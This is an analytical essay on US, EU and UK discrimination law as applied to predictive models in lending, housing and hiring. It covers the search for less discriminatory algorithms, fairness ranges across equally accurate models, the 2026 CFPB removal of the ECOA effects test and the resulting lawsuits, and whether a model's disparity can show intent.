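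This history is consistent with the proposal but doesn't establish it. The two employment decisions since 1991 that Black and colleagues cite come from the same appeals court, and in the pizza case the alternative was obvious. Requiring an employer to consider an obvious exception to a rule demands less than requiring it to train new models. In housing, Black and colleagues themselves think the proposal would probably need a new regulation. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) put the burden of showing an alternative on plaintiffs in 2013, so that neither side would have to prove a negative.

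The duty would make the most difference when a plaintiff finds a fairer model late in a dispute. Suppose an employer has used its model for two years when a plaintiff produces an equally accurate one with half the gap, and the employer adopts it the following month. On a literal reading, the employer has not refused the alternative, so the plaintiff cannot win at the third step, despite two years of rejections under the old model. Under the proposed duty, the plaintiff could still win at the second step by arguing that the employer failed to search for a fairer model before introducing the old one.

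Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in a 2019 article that Black and colleagues discuss, think it unfair to hold an employer liable for past decisions because of an alternative model it didn't know about. They would let a plaintiff win only if the employer had considered the alternative and rejected it, although a court could still order the employer to change its model for the future. Black and colleagues object that employers would then have little reason to look for fairer models. Under this rule, an employer would be safest if it trained only one model and never measured that model's disparity.

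### When to stop and what to pay

A search for fairer models could continue indefinitely. Black and colleagues answer that a company would only have to search reasonably, not find the least discriminatory model. It would record what it tried and why it stopped, and search again when it retrained the model. A court would expect more effort when the disparity was larger.

A reasonable search can still stop too early. In one case, FairPlay, a company that tests lenders' models, found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found accurate, fairer alternatives in 300. A lender that stopped at 100 might have met its duty, and a plaintiff with a larger budget could later have proved that an alternative existed. The certificates that Hays and colleagues propose could help a developer justify stopping when it did, but only for one training process.

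Black and colleagues also expect the cost of finding a fairer alternative to be modest for the relatively simple models common in hiring and lending. A developer can use disparity to choose between equally accurate models or retrain a model without some of its features. Collecting new data costs more, but the improvement in accuracy may make up for the expense. They would not let a company keep a discriminatory model just because it had already spent money on it.

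Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, suggest starting even more cheaply, by comparing different families of models before adjusting the settings of any one family. They call this a minimum viable search and demonstrate it on US mortgage records from 2021. It suits a small lender that can't afford long experiments. But comparing a few families shows little about the many models within each, so a court might reasonably expect more from a large bank.

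### How technical papers read the law

Langlade and colleagues go further than the proposed duty and write that proving business necessity includes showing that no alternative could achieve the same objectives with less discriminatory impact. This resembles the rule in *Lorillard*, but Title VII treats necessity and alternatives as separate steps with different burdens. Dai and colleagues follow the statute and describe the plaintiff's alternative as a question that arises only after the defendant has shown necessity.

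In the opening example, if the employer has already shown that its model is related to the job, the judge's decision depends on which reading applies.

| Reading | What each side must prove | Result if nobody knows whether a fairer model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII's separate steps | The plaintiff must show an available alternative | The employer wins |
| Langlade and colleagues | The employer must show that no fairer model exists | The plaintiff wins |
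| Black and colleagues | The employer must show a reasonable search, and the plaintiff can still offer an alternative | The employer wins if it searched reasonably before using the model |

Cen and colleagues state that a plaintiff can win only by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but a plaintiff also wins if the employer fails to prove necessity. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) cites Black and colleagues as having established that defendants have a duty to search for one in many contexts, but Black and colleagues had only proposed that duty.

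### Unavoidable but still unjustified

Treating the absence of alternatives as proof of necessity can also favour the defendant too much. A certified bound showing that no equally accurate model in a given class has a smaller gap defeats the plaintiff's third step for that class, but it doesn't show that the model predicts anything the job or loan requires. Duke Power would have lost *Griggs* even if every other pass mark on its tests had excluded Black candidates at the same rate, because it had no evidence that the tests predicted job performance.

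The problem is clearest with a weak model. Suppose an employer wants to predict who will stay for two years. In a sample of 500 people, the best model makes 200 errors, and a rule that predicts everyone will stay makes 205. On Langlade and colleagues' scale, a tolerance of 20 percent covers a fifth of that difference, so an acceptable alternative can make at most 201 errors. This excludes the rule, which treats everyone alike. A solver might then prove that every remaining model favours men.

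The proof would be correct, but the employer would be defending the disparity with a model that beats a blanket guess by 5 people in 500. In the Taiwanese credit example, the same 20 percent tolerance allowed 6 additional errors instead of 1, because the best model improved much more on the blanket guess. A tolerance defined this way allows the fewest additional errors for the models that improve least on a blanket guess.

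The choice of what a model predicts may also be open to challenge. Black and colleagues describe research on models that the US tax authority could use to choose whom to audit. When the researchers changed the target from whether a person had underreported tax to the amount underreported, the recommended audits shifted from lower-income and Black taxpayers towards higher-income and white ones. A fairness range computed for the first target would not have included models that predict the second. A company that calls a disparity necessary therefore has to defend its choice of target as well as the model's accuracy.

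Sometimes a model would be unacceptable however thorough the search for a fairer one. Tenant-screening systems mainly use criminal records, eviction records and credit scores, and Black and colleagues argue that past discrimination has distorted all three. If the records used to test a model share that distortion, the model can appear accurate because it reproduces the discrimination. In such a case, Black and colleagues would not accept a reasonable search as a defence.

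"Necessity" can also be used to cover things that discrimination law doesn't require. Langlade and colleagues suggest that business necessity could justify a developer's use of a larger model than it had hoped for. In their COMPAS experiments, the most accurate scoring systems needed at least 14 coefficients, while a looser tolerance allowed 5. This finding is useful for understanding readability, but a developer doesn't need a disparate impact defence for using a larger model. Model size matters legally if the defendant gives it as the reason for rejecting a fairer model.

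### How accurate is accurate enough?

One dispute over this question ended without agreement. Upstart is an online lender whose model uses information such as borrowers' education. After civil rights groups raised concerns, Upstart agreed in 2020 to let an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, look for less discriminatory versions of the model. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes the result in detail, and two of its authors advised one of the civil rights groups involved.

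The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. It then retrained the model with different features and settings. To decide which versions were accurate enough, it estimated the uncertainty in the performance score of Upstart's model. The 68 percent interval extended 10 points on either side of the average, and the 95 percent interval extended 20 points. One alternative scored within the narrower interval and significantly reduced the gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants. Another reduced them further but scored within only the wider interval.

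Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternatives would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The monitor reasoned that if the original model was good enough for Upstart despite uncertainty about its accuracy, any model within the same margin of uncertainty was probably good enough too. In its final report, the monitor warned that if a lender insists on nearly identical performance, its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". By the end of the search, which took almost two years, Upstart had already replaced the model under review.

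The monitor's rule has a statistical weakness, because the uncertainty in one model's score is usually larger than the uncertainty in the difference between two models tested on the same people. Suppose two models are tested on the same 10,000 loans, and the first is wrong on 20 percent of them and the second on 20.7 percent. Each error rate has a 95 percent margin of about 0.8 points, so the second model's error rate is inside the first one's interval. But if the models disagree on only 200 loans, and the first is right on 135 of those, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 points, and the second model is clearly worse, though only slightly.

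This helps a lender show that an alternative is less accurate, but not that the lender needs the extra accuracy. Title VII protects the employer's legitimate needs, which may require much less than the highest accuracy available. Some courts have required an alternative to be equally effective, while others require only comparable effectiveness. The Federal Housing Finance Agency took the second view in a 2021 bulletin. In the agency's view, a lender breaks the law if it keeps using a factor that makes an underwriting model only marginally better at predicting risk and causes a large disparity, because the model without that factor is a less discriminatory alternative.

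Black and colleagues would make the company justify both its measure of performance and its tolerance as part of proving necessity. Otherwise, it could keep adding requirements until no alternative qualified. They are particularly wary of a company that rejects an equally accurate model because of a vaguely explained effect on revenue. But a lender can have a good reason to consider more than the number of errors, such as the high cost of defaults. A court would have to ask for evidence of those costs and check whether the lender used the same standard before the dispute began.

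### HUD's two positions on cost

HUD's 2020 rule would have required an alternative to be "equally effective" without "imposing materially greater costs" on the defendant. A federal court stayed that rule. In 2023, HUD restored its 2013 rule and said that the Supreme Court had not required alternative housing policies to be equally effective.

Suppose a landlord screens tenants with Rule A from the earlier example of 100 applicants, the most accurate of the three rules, with 4 errors. A strict reading of the 2020 wording excludes both Rule B and Rule C as alternatives. Under the 2023 position, Rule B is probably close enough, since it makes only one more error and has a smaller disparity. Rule C, which cuts the disparity by three quarters, might also qualify if the landlord can run the business with its 9 errors.

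HUD explained in 2013 that equal effectiveness was a poor standard for housing because many housing practices are hard to measure. This reason is less convincing for predictive models, whose error rates are easy to compare. Black and colleagues rely on this ease of comparison to argue that a duty to search for fairer models is practical. The better argument for a looser standard is that a measurable difference in accuracy may still be too small to matter to the business.

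Neither HUD position specifies how much cost a defendant must accept, but some decisions suggest that it can be more than zero. The court in *Lorillard* held that avoiding the expense of changing a practice was not a valid business purpose. In 2015 and 2016, the CFPB took action against the car finance companies of Honda and Toyota, which let dealers add to customers' interest rates. It identified three possible alternative policies for each company, all of which would have required giving up some interest revenue. But courts have also rejected alternatives because of their cost, especially when it was unclear that the alternatives would reduce the disparity.

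### Cases and settlements so far

Chien and colleagues analysed 15 US legal actions over algorithmic discrimination that they had found by May 2025, including lawsuits, regulators' cases and complaints to regulators. They describe no ruling that depended on a comparison between two models.

A settlement with the insurer Allstate came closest. Customers alleged that its credit scoring led to higher premiums for minorities. Allstate denied this but agreed to introduce a new pricing algorithm. The settlement documents do not explain how Allstate developed the algorithm, so the case gives no guidance on how to compare models. In a lawsuit filed in 2022, Black homeowners accused State Farm of examining their insurance claims more closely than those of white customers. In their complaint, they explicitly ask whether an equally valid method with less impact was available, but the case was still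 pending in May 2025.

The tenant-screening company SafeRent settled a Massachusetts lawsuit for $2.28 million in 2024 and agreed to change how it treats applicants with housing vouchers. The plaintiffs had objected to its use of credit history for people whose vouchers guaranteed the landlord's rent. The dispute was mainly about what the score needed to measure, so showing the range of fairness across models as accurate as SafeRent's existing score would not have resolved it.

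### Who can get the data

A defendant usually has most of the data needed to calculate a fairness range, while a plaintiff has to ask for it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other. Cen and colleagues imagine a plaintiff challenging software that assesses video interviews. The plaintiff asks for the training data and then the model itself, and the judge refuses both requests because granting them would reveal trade secrets.

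Federal procedure allows a judge to order disclosure of trade secrets under a protective order, which might, for instance, limit access to the other side's lawyers and experts. The judge also weighs the likely benefit of a request against the burden and expense of meeting it. A plaintiff who can first show a large gap, perhaps with an estimate from small models, has a better case for access. If the employer bought its software from another company, the plaintiff may need a separate subpoena for that company's records.

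Access alone may not be enough. Chien and colleagues report that companies often give investigators incomplete or inconsistent information, sometimes because they kept poor records. Investigators may need to reconstruct an old version of a model from fragments of code and logs, or test a system using only its inputs and outputs. Because most research on fairness assumes complete training data, Chien and colleagues ask for methods that work with partial records. They also ask for faster ways to find equally accurate and less discriminatory models.

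Data on group membership is often missing too. Allstate, for example, did not record its customers' race. Investigators can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but mistakes in these estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose two groups are the same size and the method puts 15 percent of each in the wrong group, with mistakes unrelated to how the model treats people. A true gap of 20 points then appears as 14. In practice, the mistakes also depend on where people live, so the error can be larger or go the other way.

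Public data can partly make up for a defendant's refusal to share its own. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to report data on their loans, and plaintiffs suing Navy Federal Credit Union cited research based on this data to support their claim of racial disparities. Such data can reveal a gap in approvals, but a plaintiff would normally need the lender's own features and repayment records to show that an equally accurate model could have reduced it.

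### Whether a judge would admit the evidence

Before an expert can testify in federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have also considered whether researchers have tested and reviewed a method, how often it makes errors and whether the field generally accepts it.

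A certified bound is easy to check because the other side can rerun the program on the same records. But Langlade and colleagues computed their bounds on samples of 500 people, so a judge could allow an expert to report such a bound and still exclude the conclusion that a disparity is inevitable among all of a lender's applicants. Cen and colleagues' estimate from small models has no confidence interval, so an expert couldn't say how often it would wrongly find that an alternative exists. A plaintiff who tests a specific alternative on held-out data can give a conventional margin of error.

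Reliable methods can produce conflicting answers if the experts choose different model classes or tolerances. A testifying expert must disclose the data behind their opinion, but federal rules generally protect the work of a consultant who doesn't testify from disclosure. One side could therefore have a consultant try many tolerances, then ask its testifying expert to present only the most favourable one. To prevent this, a judge could have both sides agree on the data, the model class and the accuracy requirement before either expert runs the search.

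## Which anti-discrimination laws allow the argument

An equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups helps a plaintiff only under a law that covers unintended disparities, known as disparate impact. In the United States, whether such a law applies depends on the kind of decision, the state and who is suing. Credit is the clearest example, because in 2026 the agency responsible for the main federal statute on credit discrimination declared that the statute doesn't authorise disparate impact claims.

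### The effects test in credit

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop creditors from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, age and other traits in 1976. The Federal Reserve Board, which then administered the Act, wrote Regulation B to implement it. From 1977, the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, like the one in *Griggs* and *Albemarle*.

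CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which removed the test, describes how it worked. A neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a real business need of the lender that could not "reasonably be achieved as well" in a less disparate way. Under another official comment, the test could apply to neutral factors in a credit scoring system.

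A fairness range fits this wording closely. The lender's business need sets the maximum loss, and the lower end of the range shows whether a less disparate model can meet that need. The words "as well" suggest almost no tolerance for extra loss, although "reasonably" leaves room for argument. In the commentary's example, which was more lenient to lenders, a minimum income for an overdraft credit line would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness.

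In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It also directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include such liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). An executive order can't change a statute, but the CFPB cited this one when it proposed to rewrite Regulation B in November 2025. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21.

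Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test, and the comment about credit scoring no longer mentions it. A lender can still be liable for using a neutral factor as a proxy for a protected trait, but only if it intended to favour or disadvantage people with that trait. The Bureau expects the rule to reduce lenders' compliance costs and legal risk, but Jones of the Government Accountability Office reported to Congress that the Bureau has no data to estimate by how much.

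### What "on the basis of" means

The Bureau bases its main argument on how the Supreme Court has read other statutes. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's motives, and this reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII bars certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status, and the Fair Housing Act bars those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA forbids creditors to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, but it has no phrase like those in the other two laws.

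The Bureau compares the Act with the federal statute on age discrimination in employment. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), four justices found disparate impact liability in a paragraph of that statute containing "otherwise adversely affect", but not in the neighbouring paragraph, which simply bars discrimination. The Bureau also criticises the Federal Reserve Board for relying only on congressional committee reports in 1977, not on the text of the Act.

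Critics of the rule read the text differently. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that has since helped challenge the rule in court, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed ECOA. Other commenters noted that a court setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider how far the violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replies that the Court in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, and that the damages provision may refer to different degrees of intent.

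The Bureau has more trouble with section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending. Like ECOA, this section forbids a lender to "discriminate" and does not mention consequences, yet the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau answers that the Court gave little explanation, and that section 805 also contains an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, protect lenders only from claims of disparate treatment. This distinction is possible but weak, since the Bureau concedes that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after the original section. It would also mean that the same mortgage could be challenged for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act but not under ECOA, even though the two prohibitions are very similar.

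The Bureau also fears that lenders trying to avoid liability will consider race when they design their policies and will balance outcomes between groups, which could violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. This practical objection applies to any search for a fairer model. Opponents answered that the Bureau had given no examples. They also argued that approving one borrower doesn't require rejecting another, whereas it can in hiring or university admissions.

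Courts will decide whether ECOA covers disparate impact, because since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The Bureau counts two federal appeals courts that have found that it does, though with little analysis, and two others that have assumed it without deciding. No appeals court has definitively ruled it out, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. A rejected borrower can therefore still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA but has to persuade the court that the Bureau's reading is wrong.

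Even then, the borrower may not win damages. ECOA protects creditors that follow an official Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders will probably rely on this protection for decisions made after July 21, 2026.

### Two lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the District of Columbia in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the Bureau allowed too little time for comments and analysed the costs poorly, and that the Bureau's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The Alliance didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case was pending.

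On October 29, the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes it as a challenge to all three of the rule's main changes. The other two narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict loan programmes for disadvantaged groups. The filing is the latest reported step in this case.

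A victory for either group of plaintiffs may not settle whether ECOA covers disparate impact. A judge could set the rule aside because of how the Bureau made it, without deciding that question. That would bring back the effects test in Regulation B, but a lender could still argue in a later case that ECOA never authorised the test.

### Jobs and housing

The argument is more secure in employment cases because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion affects how federal agencies behave, but only an act of Congress or a court ruling can undo the provision. A rejected job applicant can therefore still use a fairer model as evidence of a less discriminatory alternative, subject to the burdens described in the previous section.

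*Inclusive Communities* is the main authority on housing. A Dallas group accused a Texas agency of allocating too many tax credits for low-income housing to mainly Black areas of the inner city and too few to white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it limited them. A plaintiff must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, and a court may not reject the defendant's justification unless the plaintiff has shown an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the defendant's legitimate needs.

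Even without a federal regulation, a tenant or mortgage applicant who offers a fairer model from the fairness range can quote the Supreme Court's decision in support, and a landlord or lender can quote it to argue that the plaintiff must find the fairer model. HUD's regulation, which it restored in 2023, sets out more detailed rules. In January 2026, HUD proposed repealing it. In May, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) still described the repeal as a proposal and noted that the Court's decision remains binding in any case.

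Suppose a bank uses the same score for mortgages and car loans, and a rejected applicant finds an equally accurate score with half the gap between groups. The applicant has the same evidence for both loans, but the law treats the two loans differently. The table also includes a hiring model for comparison.

| Decision | Federal disparate impact claim by the person rejected |
|---|---|
| Mortgage | Available under the Fair Housing Act |
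| Car loan or credit card | Available under ECOA only if the court rejects the Bureau's reading |
| Job at the bank | Available under Title VII |

The Fair Housing Act also covers home equity loans and loans to improve a home. The Federal Reserve Board still writes the ECOA rules for some car dealers that make loans.

### When agencies stop enforcing

Agencies can choose not to bring cases that the law allows. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the CFPB will no longer use disparate impact under ECOA. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

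These decisions do not take away anyone's right to sue. Borrowers can sue under ECOA and the Fair Housing Act without an agency's permission. Workers must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can go to court even if the agency takes no action.

The argument from a fairness range is still harder to use without federal enforcement. The CFPB can examine a lender's models and loan records without filing a lawsuit, so it could compute the range before accusing anyone. A private plaintiff usually has to file a plausible complaint before getting any of this data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes some mortgage data public, but no comparable public data exist for car loans or credit cards, where the legal claim is also weakest.

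A later administration could resume enforcement, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) generally allows five years to sue. The law firm Husch Blackwell advises lenders to keep monitoring disparities because housing, state and private claims are still possible.

### State laws

The National Consumer Law Center reports that every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination. Not all of these statutes cover disparate impact. The Center names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. State courts don't have to follow the CFPB's reading of ECOA when they interpret their own statutes. For the bank's car loan, the legal relevance of the fairer score may therefore depend on the applicant's state.

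In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states defended disparate impact in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The guidance describes disparate impact as covering unjustified harm to a group "even when more inclusive or less harmful options are available". The attorneys general also warn businesses that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite civil rights statutes. But the guidance creates no new rights or duties, so a plaintiff would have to rely on the underlying state laws.

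Some states are strengthening those laws. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against policies with a discriminatory effect to its fair housing law. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported in early September that California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing. The bill was not yet law because it still had to go to the governor.

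The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB's objection is much the same. If courts accept it as a constitutional principle, state laws would be vulnerable too.

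New York has applied the idea of a less discriminatory alternative to algorithms, though only in insurance. In a 2024 circular letter, the state's Department of Financial Services told insurers to test for disproportionate effects on protected groups if they use artificial intelligence or outside consumer data. Even if an insurer has a legitimate reason for such an effect, it should look for a less discriminatory variable or method that reasonably meets its business needs, and document the search. Black and colleagues propose a similar duty for employers, landlords and lenders. A fairness range would be natural evidence of such a search. The alternative only has to meet the insurer's needs "reasonably", which suggests that the insurer should consider models slightly less accurate than its own.

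California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, allow the argument less directly, by making an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. A court can consider how good and recent the tests were and what the employer did about the results. An employer that computed the range of fairness, found a much fairer model and ignored it could therefore be worse off than one that adopted it.

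### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

The European legal term for disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. The directives cover race and sex in employment and in most goods and services, but age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment. National laws often provide broader protection.

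The UK's Equality Act 2010 requires the defendant to show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". British courts often divide this into four questions, which the UK Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a case about financial sanctions. For a lender's model, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Avoiding defaults would normally qualify, but saving money is not enough by itself.
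2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim? The lender would need evidence that its model predicts default among new applicants. This is the test of suitability.
3. Could the lender have used a less harmful measure without unacceptably compromising the aim? This is the test of necessity, where a fairness range is most useful.
4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected? This is proportionality in the narrow sense.

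The EU and the UK assign the burden of proof differently from Title VII. The claimant has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant then has to prove the whole justification, including necessity. The earlier employer, whose solver could neither find a fairer model nor rule one out, wins under Title VII's separate steps, but in Europe the uncertainty counts against it. It would need a better certified bound or other convincing evidence that it had no suitable alternative. A judge would probably not make it rule out every conceivable alternative, so a thorough, documented search might be enough.

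Courts have also helped claimants who can't tell why a system disadvantages them. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees couldn't tell how their employer had set their wages. The EU's Court of Justice held that once female employees showed that women's average pay was lower than men's across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the pay system wasn't discriminatory. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had failed a promotion test at higher rates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the cause. A claimant could similarly rely on a model's unequal results without knowing which features produced them.

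The third question also leads to a different tolerance, because an alternative can be less accurate if it doesn't unacceptably compromise the aim. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the smallest gap available with the most accurate rule, Rule A, is 24 points. Allowing one additional error reduces it to 18 points (Rule B), and allowing five reduces it to 6 points (Rule C). The first additional error therefore reduces the gap by 6 points, and each of the next four by 3 points on average. An expert who reported the range at only one tolerance would hide this trade-off from the court. An employer using Rule A would have to explain why it couldn't accept Rule B's single additional error, but could more easily defend refusing Rule C.

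### When no alternative exists

Under the fourth question, a practice can be unlawful even if nothing else would work as well. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put meters 6 to 7 metres up on pylons in a mainly Roma district to prevent tampering. In other districts, it put them at about 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. The Court of Justice held that even if no other measure was as effective, the national court still had to decide whether the harm to residents was disproportionate to the company's aims. The Court indicated that the harm appeared disproportionate, partly because the practice stigmatised everyone in the district, including people who had never tampered with a meter.

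The same reasoning can apply to a model. Suppose an employer has 250 male and 250 female applicants. Its model makes 150 errors, compared with 205 from giving every applicant the same prediction, and its selection rate is 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. A solver proves that no other model in the class with 150 or fewer errors has a smaller gap.

In a US court, this employer has a good defence, because the model clearly predicts something relevant to the job and the solver has ruled out an alternative, at least within that class of models. A European court could accept this and still weigh the 55 errors avoided against the harm to women. The employer would have selected 30 more women if it had selected them at the same rate as men. The court might uphold the model if errors endangered patients or passengers, and reject it if they only meant retraining a few new employees.

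A certified lower bound on the gap between groups can therefore help either side in Europe. The higher the bound, the stronger the employer's case that a less harmful model was not available. But a higher bound also means more harm to the disadvantaged group, which makes the practice harder to justify when the court weighs that harm against the employer's aim.

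## Whether a model's place in the range can show intent

A plaintiff who can't bring a disparate impact claim has to prove intentional discrimination, which is also what the federal credit regulator now looks for. If a lender's model is near the worst end of the fairness range, the plaintiff may argue that this couldn't have happened by accident. The strength of this argument depends more on how the lender came to use the model than on the range.

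### "Because of", not "in spite of"

The leading definition of intent comes from the Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans absolute priority for many state jobs. In 1972, women still made up less than 2 percent of the armed forces, so veterans often displaced women with higher test scores. The legislators must have known that most veterans were men, but the Court upheld the law, holding that discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The decision-maker must have "selected or reaffirmed" a policy at least partly "because of", not merely "in spite of", its harm to a group.

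Foreseeable harm still counts as evidence. The Court accepted that when a law's effects on a group are this inevitable, it is reasonable to infer that legislators wanted them. But it called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The inference failed here because everyone accepted that helping veterans was legitimate, and nothing in the law's history suggested a wish to exclude women. The law also disadvantaged about 1.9 million men, compared with 3 million women. A lender whose model rejects many white applicants as well as Black ones could make a similar argument.

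Courts rarely have direct evidence of a motive, so in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp* (1977) the Supreme Court listed the circumstances they can consider instead. A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for low- and moderate-income housing. Minorities made up 18 percent of the area's population but 40 percent of the income groups eligible for the homes. The Court treated this impact as a starting point, then looked at the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure or criteria, and statements in the minutes. The village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and followed its usual procedures, so the plaintiffs lost.

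Training logs and emails can serve as evidence of how a lender chose a model, as meeting minutes do for other decisions. If a lender normally deploys its most accurate candidate but this time chose a less accurate one with a larger gap between groups, it would have to explain why.

Impact alone is enough to show intent only if nothing but race can explain the pattern. A model in the Rashomon set will seldom meet that standard, because its accuracy provides another explanation.

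Both cases involve constitutional claims against public bodies, but courts consider similar evidence in claims against private firms. Under Title VII, a plaintiff need only show that a protected trait was "a motivating factor" in the employer's decision, even if the employer had other motives.

### A fairer alternative as evidence of pretext

*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) links alternatives to intent. The Supreme Court wrote that if a plaintiff showed that another test would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect, this would be evidence that the employer was using its own test as a "pretext" for discrimination.

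The passage gives a plaintiff limited support. In the next sentence, the Court said it was deciding only whether Albemarle's tests were job related, so it didn't apply the idea to any actual alternative. The Court also described the alternative as evidence, not proof. If an employer has never heard of a fairer test, the test's existence reveals little about the employer's motives.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court linked pretext to an employer's refusal of an equally effective alternative offered by the plaintiffs. The Court said such a refusal "would belie" the employer's claim to have nondiscriminatory reasons. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991 to undo *Wards Cove*, so a plaintiff is safer citing *Albemarle*.

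The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) would bring intent back into disparate impact cases. Its central claim, quoted in Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), is that the law prohibits only practices "that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The Office would presume that common selection procedures are job related, and would require the plaintiff's alternative to be equally effective. If courts agreed, a fairer model would matter mainly as evidence of the employer's motives, and a plaintiff would struggle to justify any loss tolerance above zero.

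### One lender, four records

Suppose a lender's model approves white applicants 19 percentage points more often than Black applicants. An expert calculates that equally accurate models of the same kind have gaps of 4 to 20 points. The lender's files might contain any of these four records:

| What the lender did | What it knew about the gap | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained one model and never measured the gap | Nothing | Very weak |
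| Trained 200 models and kept the most accurate | Nothing | Weak, because accuracy explains the choice |
| Compared five equally accurate models and kept the one with the largest gap | The gaps of all five | Strong, unless it had another reason |
| Refused an equally accurate model with a gap of 8 points | The gaps of both models | Depends on its reasons for refusing |

The expert would report the same range in every case, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the lender knew or which models it considered.

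A lender that trained only one model didn't choose it over a fairer one. A plaintiff could argue that the lender deliberately avoided measuring the gap, but would need separate evidence, such as an email telling staff not to look.

The lender that trained 200 models did choose among them, but for a reason unrelated to race. It can support this explanation by applying its selection rule to the original files and showing that the rule selects the same model.

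The Massachusetts legislators couldn't give veterans priority without putting most women at a disadvantage, so it was plausible that they chose the policy in spite of that harm. The lender, by contrast, had four other models that were equally accurate and less harmful, so accuracy can't explain why it kept the one with the largest gap. It may have had another reason, such as the model being easier to explain to customers. Or its staff may not have cared about the gap, which is not the same as wanting it.

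Repetition would strengthen the case. Someone who picks one of five models without considering their gaps will pick the one with the largest gap a fifth of the time. If the lender retrains every year, gets five new equally accurate models each time and picks the one with the largest gap four years in a row, the probability of this happening by chance is $(1/5)^4$, or 1 in 625.

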